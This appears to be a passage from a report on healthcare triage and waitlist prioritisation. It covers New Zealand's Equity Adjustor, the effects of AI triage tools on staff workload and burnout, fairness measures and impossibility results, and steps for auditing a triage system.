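Another change gives transplant priority, outside the score, to people with long-term liver disease whose organs suddenly start to fail. They are often young adults, and 70% of them used to die within 28 days, according to the British Liver Trust (2024). Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Registration process for non-standard liver indication requests* (2026), they receive offers through a separate tier. Only 22 of the 932 adults who joined the non-emergency list in 2024–25 had this condition, so most younger patients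 still depend on the score.

### Auckland's Equity Adjustor

New Zealand's Equity Adjustor is a difficult test case for equity weights. A surgeon and an analyst at Auckland's public hospital service built the score for urology patients, and the service later extended it to all its planned surgery. It took into account the patient's specialty, clinical priority (from P1, the most urgent, to P4), days on the list, ethnicity, how deprived their neighbourhood was and whether they lived outside Auckland.

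The first version added one point a day for Māori patients, who belong to New Zealand's indigenous people, and for Pacific patients. Health New Zealand's *Equity Adjusted Risk Score* (2021) gives the number of days that patients needed to reach 60 points:

| Clinical priority | Without the adjustor | With the adjustor |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 | 12 |
| P2 | 39 | 34 |
| P3 | 79 | 69 |
| P4 | 159 | 129 |

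A later version used a starting score, daily points that increased after a set date, and additions for deprivation and distance. *Equity Adjustor Implementation Guidelines* (Khokhar, 2022) works through the score of a Māori P2 patient who lived outside Auckland in one of the most deprived areas and had waited 436 days. Of her 3,113 points, 2,863 came from waiting, 160 from the starting score, 70 from deprivation and 20 from distance. By then she was gaining 7 points a day from waiting, so deprivation had moved her forward by about 10 days and distance by about 3.

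Ethnicity affected priority much more than deprivation or distance did, because it changed both the starting score and the daily points. In general surgery, Māori and Pacific P3 patients began to gain points faster after 90 days, and other P3 patients after 110. Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024), the report of an independent panel, found that deprivation and distance had minimal effects over a year and that only the date when faster scoring began had a larger effect than ethnicity. It was therefore accurate but misleading for officials to stress, as the NZ Herald reported, that ethnicity was only one of five factors.

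The score decided when staff contacted a patient to book surgery, and clinicians could override it. Its designers intended nobody to overtake a more urgent patient who had waited equally long. The panel found an exception in urology, where after about five months a Māori P3 patient could overtake a P1 patient who was neither Māori nor Pacific. By then, most P1 patients would already have a booking.

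The argument for the adjustor was that Māori and Pacific patients had lost time before they joined the list. The panel found strong evidence of inequality at every stage of care, from seeing a GP to recovering from surgery. Greg Williams, a Health New Zealand official, said the calculation was "trying to undo some of the upstream inequity" (McBeth, 2024, *Equity adjustor for surgical wait lists stopped*).

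Delays on the list itself were less consistent, at least in urology. In May 2020, Māori P4 patients on the list had waited an average of 103 days, Pacific patients 104 and all others 100. Among P3 patients, the averages were 57, 118 and 60. An adjustment for Māori patients in that service therefore had to be justified mainly by what had happened to them before they joined the list.

Several surgeons objected to the adjustor's use of ethnicity. As with race-aware overbooking, the objection is that a wealthy Māori patient could go ahead of a poor European one with the same illness and wait. The small weight for deprivation made the objection stronger. According to the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*, a Māori surgeons' group replied that wealth does not protect Māori from worse health, so ethnicity is a risk factor in itself. If so,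 a score that used only deprivation would miss part of the disadvantage Māori face.

That reply justifies counting ethnicity but doesn't show how many points it should add. New Zealand law allows measures that help groups disadvantaged by discrimination if the measures are rational and proportionate. Judging whether the points are proportionate requires knowing the size of the disadvantage, which nobody had calculated. The developers chose the points by discussion and trial and error. The race-aware overbooking rule, by contrast, bases its correction on the expected gap in waiting times.

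A similar tool in the south of the country shows how arbitrary the weights were. For a routine patient there, being Māori or Pacific was worth as much as 280 days of waiting, and living in the most deprived areas was worth 840. The two hospital services had the same aim but ranked ethnicity and poverty in opposite order, and neither had derived its weights from local data.

The panel concluded that adjusting for inequality was legally and ethically justifiable, but that neither tool met good standards for developing an algorithm. It couldn't tell whether the tools had reduced inequality, because hospitals had introduced other measures at the same time and waits had sometimes begun to improve beforehand. It found no evidence of harm, but this is weak reassurance because neither hospital service had collected data on harm. Some staff interviewed about the Auckland tool couldn't fully explain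 how it worked.

The panel recommended keeping both tools, under conditions, while experts improved them. Health New Zealand rejected that recommendation but accepted the panel's other five, and in August 2024 it announced that Auckland would stop using the adjustor. The south and Northland, which had also used the Auckland tool, had already stopped. RNZ's *Health NZ drops equity adjustor tool* (2024) reports that the health minister, Shane Reti, supported the decision. Auckland went back to its previous system, in which clinicians' priority scores vary between districts. The panel had described the results of such systems as "not neutral", but evaluating them was outside its remit.

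## Workload and burnout among clinicians and clerical staff

Changing how patients are prioritised also changes the work of the staff who treat them. Vendors and health services often say that triage software relieves tired staff, and some of it may. Whether it does depends partly on which aspect of the work one measures.

Suppose a GP has a three-hour session with nine simple patients, who need 5 minutes each, and nine complex ones, who need 15. Software then starts sending the simple patients to a pharmacy. If the practice fills the freed time with more complex patients, the GP's throughput falls from 18 patients per three-hour session to 12, and every patient is complex. If her manager still expects 18, the session takes four and a half hours.

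None of these figures measures burnout, which is lasting exhaustion, detachment from patients and a reduced sense of accomplishment caused by work. Researchers measure burnout with questionnaires and use others for the strain of a particular task, most often NASA-TLX, on which staff rate such things as mental demand, time pressure and effort. The GP might finish on time but feel worse because she had no easy cases to give her a break, or work late but mind less because she no longer spends her mornings on coughs that a pharmacist could handle.

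### The case that better triage relieves staff

Crowding puts strain on staff. In interviews for *Assessments Under Pressure*, emergency triage nurses stressed how much overcrowding and staff shortages affected their ability to work safely. Better triage should reduce crowding, send fewer patients to the wrong place and leave less work to repeat, which would address one cause of this strain.

Some staff say AI triage helps them. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* describes KATE, a tool at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts that suggests an Emergency Severity Index level and flags data entry errors. Ken Shanahan, a senior director there, said nurses found their documentation easier and more accurate, and that fewer patients left without being seen. But this is a manager's account without workload figures, and other improvement projects were running at the same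 time. Chinese emergency nurses interviewed for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* also believed that triage software helped them decide faster and eased the pressure on them.

Supporters of this argument assume, usually without saying so, that staff keep the time the software saves. A nurse who saves half an hour in a shift could take her break or finish her notes before going home, but her hospital could instead give her more patients.

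### More visits without more staff

Levin and colleagues report in their financial follow-up that visits to the three Yale New Haven emergency departments that introduced the TriageGO tool rose by 9.6%, from 81,464 to 89,259 in 180 days. The departments had no additional staff or space. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, though how much of that was profit depends on how one counts costs.

| | Before | After, hospital management's view | After, public policy view |
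|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $138.3 million | $153.7 million | $153.7 million |
| Costs | $130.3 million | $133.2 million | $144.8 million |
| Margin | $8.0 million | $20.6 million | $8.9 million |

Only the revenue comes from billing records. The researchers estimated the costs, starting from an assumed margin of 5.8%.

In the management view, 70% of costs are fixed, including the wages of staff who would be on duty anyway. An extra visit adds only about $370 to costs, while the average visit brings in about $1,700, so the margin grows by $12.6 million. In the public policy view, the average visit costs as much as before, and the margin grows by only $0.9 million. Most of the difference is the cost of staff time, which the management view treats as fixed.

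Multiplying visits by the median stay gives a total only about 3% higher than before, so staff probably had about as many patients in the department at any moment. But over the 180 days they assessed, treated and discharged nearly 10% more people, which likely meant more work per shift. The study measured neither workload nor burnout, though its opening lists burnout among the harms of crowding.

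Levin and colleagues also modelled a department where demand isn't growing, in which a 5% gain in efficiency would let the hospital cut overtime and agency staff by 5%. Staff worn out by overtime might welcome that, but those who rely on the pay might not. The financial incentive is much stronger where waiting patients can fill the freed capacity. From the management perspective, the hospital could pay up to $66.02 a visit for a tool that brought in more patients, but only $8.00 for one that reduced overtime. Staff don't keep the saved time in either of the modelled cases.

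The financial results come from the same uncontrolled comparison as the tool's other results, and Danaher, the seller's parent company, funded the analysis. Some of the extra visits would probably have happened anyway because patients were returning to hospitals after the pandemic. If so, the tool earned the hospital less than reported, but staff still had to handle the extra patients.

### Shorter consultations in a randomised trial

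*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial involving 2,069 patients of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first described their illness to a chatbot called PreA, some of them with a staff member's help. The specialist then read the chatbot's report, which included possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without help and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7%.

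Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, 15.3% more than the 24.8 seen by matched colleagues outside it. If two-thirds of their patients used the chatbot, which was the maximum, the specialists would have spent about 102 minutes of each shift in consultations and 5 minutes reading reports, compared with 109 minutes of consultations for their colleagues. Nearly all the time saved would have gone to additional patients.

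Waiting times were about the same for both groups of doctors, at 34 and 35 minutes. Patients took on some of the work, spending about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot to save the doctor 1.3 minutes.

Even so, 54.1% of the specialists thought the chatbot reduced their workload. A doctor who starts with a good history may find each patient easier and not mind seeing four more. However, the comparison of patients per shift wasn't randomised, and doctors can set their own pace. The trial didn't measure burnout, and its results may not carry over to countries where consultations last 10 minutes or more.

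A second trial tested a chatbot at an outpatient reception, with nurses reviewing any answer that the system flagged as uncertain. According to *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, patients had to repeat questions in 3.2% of cases with the chatbot and 14.4% with nurses alone, and negative emotions arose in 2.4% and 7.8% respectively. Fewer tense exchanges could make a nurse's day better, but they aren't a measure of burnout. The system failed to flag 6 of 40 answers that needed review, so nurses couldn't rely on the alerts alone.

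### Full sessions and harder cases

Even a tool that saves time on average can make some days much worse. Suppose a clinic has nine 20-minute slots and books 12 patients, each with a 25% chance of not coming. On average nine attend, which fills the session exactly. But about 39% of sessions overrun because ten or more attend, and about 16% overrun by at least 40 minutes because 11 or 12 do. The doctor has gaps on other days, but these don't shorten the sessions that overrun. The receptionist has to explain the delays to waiting patients.

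A clinic that reports only average overtime would miss how often sessions run very late. It could instead publish the share of sessions that run more than half an hour late, and stop adding patients when that share gets too high.

Removing simple cases also shifts the burden, as with the GP whose coughs and colds went to the pharmacy. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that an AI voice agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds in a pilot. If the calls that still reach nurses are the worrying ones, a nurse who used to take 30 mixed calls may now take 30 difficult ones, or may take ten and have time to think about each, which would be an improvement. The reported figure doesn't show which happened, and some callers may still reach a nurse after speaking to the agent.

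AI triage can also shift work to staff with less training or lower pay. A 2024 magazine from National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, quotes the health system Kaiser as saying that AI sorting of patients' messages helped regional staff resolve about a third of them before they reached a doctor. Nurses told the union that medical assistants received the messages that didn't go to doctors.

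### Checking and overriding software

When software recommends a decision, staff must also decide whether to believe it. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, call this extra work "verification burden". In one study they reviewed, a tool that predicted sepsis in a children's emergency department raised the NASA-TLX workload score from 43 to 57.

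Decision support can also reduce workload. In a simulation that Gong and colleagues also reviewed, a tool for massive blood transfusions lowered the workload score from 64.5 with paper guidance to 57.1. The difference may be that the transfusion tool helped staff with a decision they already had to make, whereas the sepsis tool interrupted them with alerts.

The time a task takes and the strain it causes can also change separately. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians wrote faster when they used an AI draft but spent longer reading first, so their total time in the inbox was about the same. In another study of AI drafts, included in Gong and colleagues' review, physicians' task load fell from 61.3 to 47.3. Correcting a draft may feel easier than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes as long.

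Checking software's output is more frustrating when staff can't act on what they find. National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024. Half said their employer used software to estimate acuity, meaning how ill an inpatient is and how many hours of nursing they will need. Of those, 69% said the software's estimate didn't match their own. Where hospitals used scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they couldn't change the scores.

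Nurses also told the union that acuity software often rates patients too low, and that the hospital then assigns too few nurses to the next shift. The software relies on what nurses have typed into the record. On a busy ward they update it later, so patients look less ill than they are. If that is right, the software underestimates staffing needs most on the wards that are already overstretched.

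The union campaigns for more staff and against hasty use of AI, and members with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The 69% figure also doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right when they disagreed. But a nurse who can't correct a score gets no benefit from the work of checking it. UMass Memorial took the opposite approach with KATE, assuring its nurses that they had the final say and wouldn't get into trouble for overriding the tool.

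Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. They also point out that there is little evidence on who bears the costs. Their report, *AI Comes for Nursing*, was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

### Reminder calls at an NHS trust

Using a no-show model to offer patients help is fairer than using it to overbook them, but staff have to make the phone calls. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) followed nine outpatient services at a large English NHS trust in 2024. Clerical staff were supposed to phone patients, starting with those at highest risk of missing an appointment, and offer help such as transport or an interpreter.

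The trust's business case assumed that calling patients needed no extra resources because staff were already in contact with them. In the first phase, services called between 3% and 39% of eligible patients. One of the two busiest services made 1,980 calls in 12 weeks. If a proper conversation takes five minutes, calling all its eligible patients would have taken about 35 hours a week, roughly one full-time job.

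Staff coped by cutting the reminder calls short, sometimes to 20 seconds. Most didn't use the script, so they reminded patients of the appointment date without asking what help they needed. Some didn't know how to book transport or an interpreter, and others couldn't reschedule an appointment themselves. One person said they hadn't signed up to work in a call centre, and called in sick the next day. Two services stopped within weeks because of sickness and lack of cover.

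The pressure on staff also affected which patients got a call. Some staff openly avoided patients who didn't speak English, assuming someone else would ring them. Observers noticed others apparently skipping names that weren't obviously British. The model may have correctly ranked these patients as needing help, but overstretched staff still passed over them, so a fair score is not enough unless staff have the time and training to act on it.

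Non-attendance fell significantly in three of the nine services, but all three were also trying other ways to reduce it, and one had called only 3% of its patients. In the second phase, non-attendance fell in one of the four services that took part, from 20.4% to 19.1%. Staff who already made reminder calls found the work manageable, and some managers valued the chance to refill cancelled slots. The trust kept the model but made it optional for services and developed a calculator to estimate the staff time it needs. Laverty and colleagues didn't measure burnout, and the sick leave they describe had many possible causes.

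### From telephone triage to online forms

General practice tried to reduce its workload through triage before AI arrived. ESTEEM, a randomised trial published in 2014, recruited 21,000 patients who asked for same-day appointments at 42 English practices. Under its protocol, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of telephone triage*, some practices had a GP phone these patients first, some had a nurse phone them using decision-support software, and the rest carried on as usual.

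Both kinds of triage increased the number of contacts with primary care over the next 28 days, according to *Process evaluation for complex interventions in health services research*. Only 12% of patients in the nurse group had a single contact. The triage call is itself a contact, so it saves work only if it settles the problem or makes the next appointment much shorter. In *Digital Triage in General Practice*, the blogger amcunningham72 gives the increase as 33% and adds that triage appeared safe and cost about the same, but didn't reduce clinicians' total contact time. Nurse triage may still have freed some GP time by moving work to nurses.

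*Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* reached a similar conclusion about workload for a later scheme, in which patients spoke to a GP by phone before getting any appointment. Online triage might do better because patients fill in the form without using staff time, but in most systems a person still has to read it.

amcunningham72 compared about 6,000 English practices using NHS data for February 2026. For a practice with 10,000 patients, the figures work out as follows. The smaller set of practices with telephone data supplied the first two rows.

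| Per working day | Third of practices with fewest online requests | Third with most |
|---|---|---|
| Answered calls and online requests | 207 | 255 |
| Of these, between 8am and 10am | 60 | 84 |
| Appointments | About 230 | About 250 |

The practices with the most online requests receive more than 120 forms a day. About two-thirds of these are clinical, and if a clinician spends three minutes on each, reading them takes about four hours a day. Much of that work never appears in the appointment statistics, so a manager who divides appointments by staff will underestimate how busy the practice is.

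Some of the additional requests probably come from people who used to give up on the phone, so they reflect better access as well as more work. Patients with long-term conditions may get worse care if the extra work leaves staff less time for routine reviews. Slightly fewer patients with diabetes met all their treatment targets at the practices with the most online requests, 45.1% against 46.2%. These figures compare practices in a single month, though, and some practices may have adopted online forms because they were already busy. The data also don't separate practices that use AI from those where staff sort every form themselves.

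### Burnout after AI triage

Claims that AI reduces burnout in health care rest mostly on studies of software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Gong and colleagues found 21 studies that measured strain or burnout with established questionnaires, and 13 tested this kind of software. In one, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Three such studies together suggest that the odds of burnout roughly halve, but the clinicians were volunteers and early adopters. The reviewers had low certainty in this result, and they estimate that the effect in a new setting could be anything from a very large fall in the odds to a substantial rise.

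Those results don't transfer to triage. Automatic notes remove a task that many doctors dislike, whereas triage software changes who the next patient is and may add a recommendation to check. Triage systems were eligible for Gong and colleagues' review, but none of the 21 studies tested one. The review also excluded non-clinical administrative staff, such as the receptionists and clerks who handle forms and make reminder calls. For *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) searched eleven years of research for evidence on workload, safety or performance, and only eight studies met their criteria.

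No study described here measured burnout before and after a service introduced AI triage, so nobody can yet say whether AI triage reduces or increases burnout. A hospital could find out at little cost by giving clinicians and clerical staff a burnout questionnaire before it installs a tool and again six and twelve months later. It would also need to record overtime and missed breaks.

A hospital could also agree beforehand how much of the saved time staff will keep. If a chatbot saves a specialist 1.3 minutes on each of 25 patients, she gains about half an hour per shift. The hospital could use half of that to see five more people and leave her the rest for notes, a break or a patient who needs longer.

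## Measures of fair ranking and why they conflict

Researchers have no agreed measure of whether a queue is fair. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness measures, only 19 of them designed for health care. Four measures cover the most common complaints about triage.

In the symbols below, U means that a patient is truly urgent and N means that she is not. H and L mean that she gets a high or low score, W is her waiting time, and E is an average. P(L | U, A) is the probability that an urgent patient in group A gets a low score.

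- Equal waiting time at equal need: E(W | U, A) = E(W | U, B), and likewise for patients who are not urgent.
- Equal undertriage rates: P(L | U, A) = P(L | U, B).
- Equal overtriage rates: P(H | N, A) = P(H | N, B).
- Calibration within each group: P(U | s, A) = P(U | s, B) = s, for every score s. Of patients with a score of 60%, for example, 60% are urgent in both groups.

Waiting time matters most directly to patients, who are in pain or danger while they wait, whatever the cause of the delay. The sickest patients, and anyone investigating a death in a waiting room, would look first at undertriage. Overtriage harms other people in the queue. If group A is overtriaged more often than group B, those harmed include non-urgent patients in B, who wait longer than non-urgent patients in A.

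Calibration matters to the nurse or doctor who reads the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that calibration "is what makes the score usable at all" for a doctor who uses a single threshold. If "30%" means 30% for men but 15% for women, using one cutoff for everybody will rank some women too high or some men too low.

### Two groups and one calibrated score

Suppose a score marks patients in two groups as high or low urgency. In both groups, 60% of patients marked high and 10% of those marked low are truly urgent. Patients marked high wait 10 minutes and the rest wait 60.

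| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly urgent | 300 | 150 |
| Marked high | 400, of whom 240 are urgent | 100, of whom 60 are urgent |
| Marked low | 600, of whom 60 are urgent | 900, of whom 90 are urgent |
| Undertriage rate | 60 of 300 (20%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Overtriage rate | 160 of 700 (23%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |
| Average wait of urgent patients | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

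The score is calibrated, and the hospital treats patients with the same score alike. Yet the score misses urgent patients three times as often in group B as in group A, and urgent patients in group B wait twice as long on average.

This gap follows from arithmetic, not from anyone's choice. If h is the share of a group marked high, then 0.6h + 0.1(1 − h) must equal the share who are urgent, so h is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. Because so few patients in group B are marked high, most of its urgent patients are among the 900 marked low.

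The overtriage rate here is the number of patients wrongly marked high divided by the number who could have waited. A hospital that divides by the number marked high instead would get 40% in both groups and find no difference between them.

### The impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these figures. If p is the share of a group who are urgent and v is the share of its high-marked patients who are urgent, then

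overtriage rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − undertriage rate)

For group A this is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8, or 23%. For group B it is 0.15/0.85 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.4, or 5%. If v is the same in both groups but p differs, the groups can't have both equal undertriage and equal overtriage, as long as the score produces some false alarms.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that can take any value. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for urgent patients in both groups, and the same average score for non-urgent patients in both groups. (The proof isn't specific to medicine, so they used the terms "positive" and "negative" cases.) A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share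 of urgent patients. The example fails the second condition, because urgent patients have an average score of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including when triage nurses assign them.

Both papers respond to a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its scores were roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. A high score harms a defendant, so the group with the higher reoffending rate suffers more from false alarms. In triage, a high score brings earlier care, so urgent patients are harmed when they are scored too low, which happens more often in the group with the lower rate of urgent cases. That group might include people without a regular doctor, if they bring more minor problems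 to the emergency department.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a debate among philosophers about which measure to give up. Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfectly accurate score could be calibrated for all of them. Babic and Johnson King treat the ratio of false alarms to misses as a sign of whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. That ratio is 160 to 60 in group A and 40 to 90 in group B.

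A hospital can use different measures for the score and the queue. It can require the score that the nurse reads to be calibrated, and judge the resulting queue by undertriage and waiting time.

Even equal undertriage rates may not change much for patients. The UTICalc calculator estimates the chance of a urinary infection in young children with fever, to help doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter. A later version dropped race as an input and added the length of the fever and any history of infection. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) found that this narrowed the gap between Black and other children in how often the calculator caught infections, but barely changed expected outcomes. However, the researchers valued outcomes by what care costs the insurer or family, which is a poor measure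 of a child's pain.

### Gaps that a hospital can still reduce

The theorems show that some gap must remain when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but not that the present gap is the smallest possible. The gap is also small when base rates are close. If 270 of group B's patients were urgent instead of 150, the score would miss 24% of them, close to A's 20%. This helps explain why *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) found many models that met supposedly incompatible criteria to within a small margin.

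Better information can shrink a large gap. Suppose nurses ask a few more questions, and now 80% of patients marked high and 5% of those marked low are urgent. The improved score is still calibrated in both groups, but it misses only 11% of A's urgent patients and 29% of B's. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, recommend this approach when a gap comes from too little data on one group or from something nobody measured. They found that collecting more data often reduced such gaps without making the model less accurate.

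A hospital can also use a separate threshold for each group. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed that under certain conditions a score can stay calibrated while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. Researchers in Oman plan to use separate thresholds if their model's miss rate differs between groups of children by more than 10 percentage points, according to *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*.

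In the example, using separate thresholds to equalise undertriage causes the hospital to miss 75 more urgent patients overall. The hospital has 500 places in its fast queue, one for each patient marked high. To equalise undertriage, it has to move 150 places from A's high-marked patients to B's low-marked patients. It then misses half the urgent patients in each group. Of the patients who lose a place, 60% are urgent, compared with 10% of those who gain one, so the hospital misses 90 more urgent patients in A and 15 fewer in B. A score with more than two levels would allow a better exchange, because the hospital could choose the B patients just below the cutoff.

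The remaining option is to add fast places. Lowering B's undertriage rate to A's 20% without taking places from anyone would require 600 more.

| | Fast places used | Urgent patients missed in A | Urgent patients missed in B | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 500 | 20% | 60% | 150 |
| Separate thresholds | 500 | 50% | 50% | 225 |
| Added capacity | 1,100 | 20% | 20% | 90 |
| Better information | 467 | 11% | 29% | 77 |

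Extra staff could instead shorten the slow queue. If patients marked low priority waited 20 minutes rather than 60, urgent patients would wait an average of 12 minutes in A and 16 in B. Undertriage rates would remain as unequal, but the difference in average waiting time would fall from 20 minutes to 4.

Lazar and Stone's test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts a model as unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. A hospital can't pass this test by citing the theorem that fairness measures conflict if it hasn't tried to get better information on group B.

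### Levelling down in a queue

A gap can also close because the better-off group loses its advantage and nobody gains. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine software that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers can lower the risk threshold for Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk. The software then misses more cancers in white patients, with no benefit to Black patients.

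When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, both reached equality partly by making results worse for the better-off group. Reporting only the size of the gap would hide this. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) therefore recommends publishing each group's results too.

The objection to levelling down is weaker in a queue, because a place that one patient gives up can go to another. Philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its value to its holder depends on where they stand relative to others. In an abstract posted in Crooked Timber's *More on Positional Goods* (2004), they argue that levelling down such a good can make somebody better off in absolute terms. A place in a queue fits their definition well, since fifth place is worth more than tenth only because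 fewer people are ahead.

In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about fixed capacity, where levelling down would mean deliberately leaving places empty. They also prove that a service that uses its fixed capacity to minimise the harm to the worst-off group ends up with equal harm in every group.

Moving 150 places from A to B helps some urgent patients in B, so it is not levelling down. It is still a bad exchange, because it misses six more patients in A for each additional one it finds in B. If the hospital instead moved 200 of A's high-marked patients to the slow queue and left their places empty, both groups would have an undertriage rate of 60%. That would be levelling down, and it should not count as progress.

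At UCSF, Fast Pass offers patients appointments that others have cancelled, and Chinese speakers accept fewer of these offers than English speakers do. Switching Fast Pass off would remove that difference. But if staff then left the slots empty, some patients would lose an earlier appointment and no Chinese speaker would gain one.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a maximum rate of harm for every group instead of requiring equal rates, and Matos and colleagues also favour a minimum acceptable performance for all. Suppose the hospital promises to miss no more than 30% of urgent patients in either group. It would need 900 fast places to do so with the original score, but only 467 with the better one. Such a minimum standard doesn't reward making anybody worse off, and managers can use it to see when rearranging the queue won't be enough.

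### The missed patients who vanish from the figures

All these calculations assume that the hospital knows which patients were truly urgent, but it finds out only about those whose condition someone investigated. The others may have gone home with self-care advice, given up waiting, or seen a doctor who didn't order the relevant test.

Suppose staff eventually examine all the patients the score marked low in group A but only a tenth of those in group B, chosen at random, and the records count the unexamined patients as not urgent. Group B then appears to have 69 urgent patients instead of 150, and 9 missed ones instead of 90. Its recorded undertriage rate is 13% rather than 60%, so group B looks safer than group A even though the score serves it worse.

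*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examined the effect of this practice on models. It reported significantly lower testing rates for Black patients than for white patients on several common tests in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records. A model trained on the records in the example would put the risk of B's low-marked patients at 1% instead of 10%, and staff who trusted it would test even fewer of them. Chang and colleagues showed that unequal testing doesn't make a model rank one group worse if the groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same link between those characteristics and illness, but they consider this unlikely in practice.

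Leaving out the unexamined patients doesn't solve the problem. B's measured undertriage rate is still 13%, because staff examined all of B's high-marked patients and few of the others. A model's predictions can fill in the missing outcomes, but their errors distort the fairness measure, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains. Without any assumption about the 810 unexamined patients, B's true undertriage rate could be anywhere from 13% to 93%.

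The share of each group marked high, 40% in A and 10% in B, can be calculated without outcome data. Matos and colleagues consider such measures more suitable when the recorded outcomes reflect unequal care. But equal shares would be the wrong target if group A really has twice as many urgent patients.

Another weakness of waiting-time figures is that they usually compare patients with the same triage level rather than the same need. Sangal, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care*, analysed 314,763 visits to two emergency departments. In 28.8% of visits, someone with a less urgent level, or with the same level and a later arrival, went ahead of the patient. This happened 11% more often to patients on Medicaid than to privately insured patients, and 5% more often to Black and Hispanic patients than to white patients. But if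 a nurse had wrongly given an urgent patient level 3, the comparison would treat a level 3 wait as correct for that patient.

At a Boston emergency department, Black patients waited a median of 31 minutes for a doctor and white patients waited 24, according to *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* (Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues, 2025). After adjustment for age, sex and triage level, the difference was 3.2 minutes. Adjusting for triage level rightly removes differences due to urgency, but it also removes any delay that nurses caused by giving Black patients too low a level.

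Carreras Tartak and colleagues also left out visits with no recorded time for seeing a doctor or for the decision on where the patient should go next. They report excluding 1% of visits, but the share calculated from their counts is 9%. Some of those patients may have left before a doctor reached them. In Sangal and colleagues' data, patients overtaken by others were slightly more likely to leave before their care was complete, so being overtaken can remove a patient from the figures.

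Keeping patients who leave before being seen in the data doesn't fully correct the average wait. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) simulates a call centre in which a caller's wait ends when she hangs up. Measured that way, a patient who leaves after one hour counts as a one-hour wait, even if she would have waited four hours to see a doctor. A hospital can learn more by following up random samples of the patients who left and of those given low scores to find out how ill they were.

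## Auditing a system and the legal duties behind it

Following up patients who left or got low scores is one part of an audit, a planned check of how a system affects patients. A hospital can't leave the audit to the vendor, whose accuracy figures usually come from other hospitals and don't include local waiting times. An audit can also provide evidence that the hospital has met its legal duties, though these are far lighter for an overbooking model than for an emergency triage model.

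### Eight steps

1. Write down the decision and the alternative rule. "The model estimates the risk of critical care" describes a prediction, while "patients below a 2% risk go to level 4" describes a decision. The alternative might be nurses using ESI alone, or a lottery for shared slots.
2. List who never enters the queue. In an emergency department, this includes people who leave before triage and people whom an app sent elsewhere. In a clinic, it includes patients whose referral never led to a booking. Where the hospital can't count them, the audit should say so.
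3. Check the outcome the model learned from. For a model that predicts admission, auditors look for ill patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. For a no-show model, they check whether the records separate patients who stayed away from patients who never received the appointment letter.
4. Compare waits and missed urgent patients between groups, at the threshold staff use, with a range of uncertainty around each figure.
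5. Run the model silently on live patients. Nurses triage as usual while the computer stores the level it would have recommended, and the hospital then follows up everyone the model would have moved down. A clinic can do the same with timetables it generates but doesn't use.
6. After launch, log every override, with the recommendation, the final decision, the reason and how full the department was.
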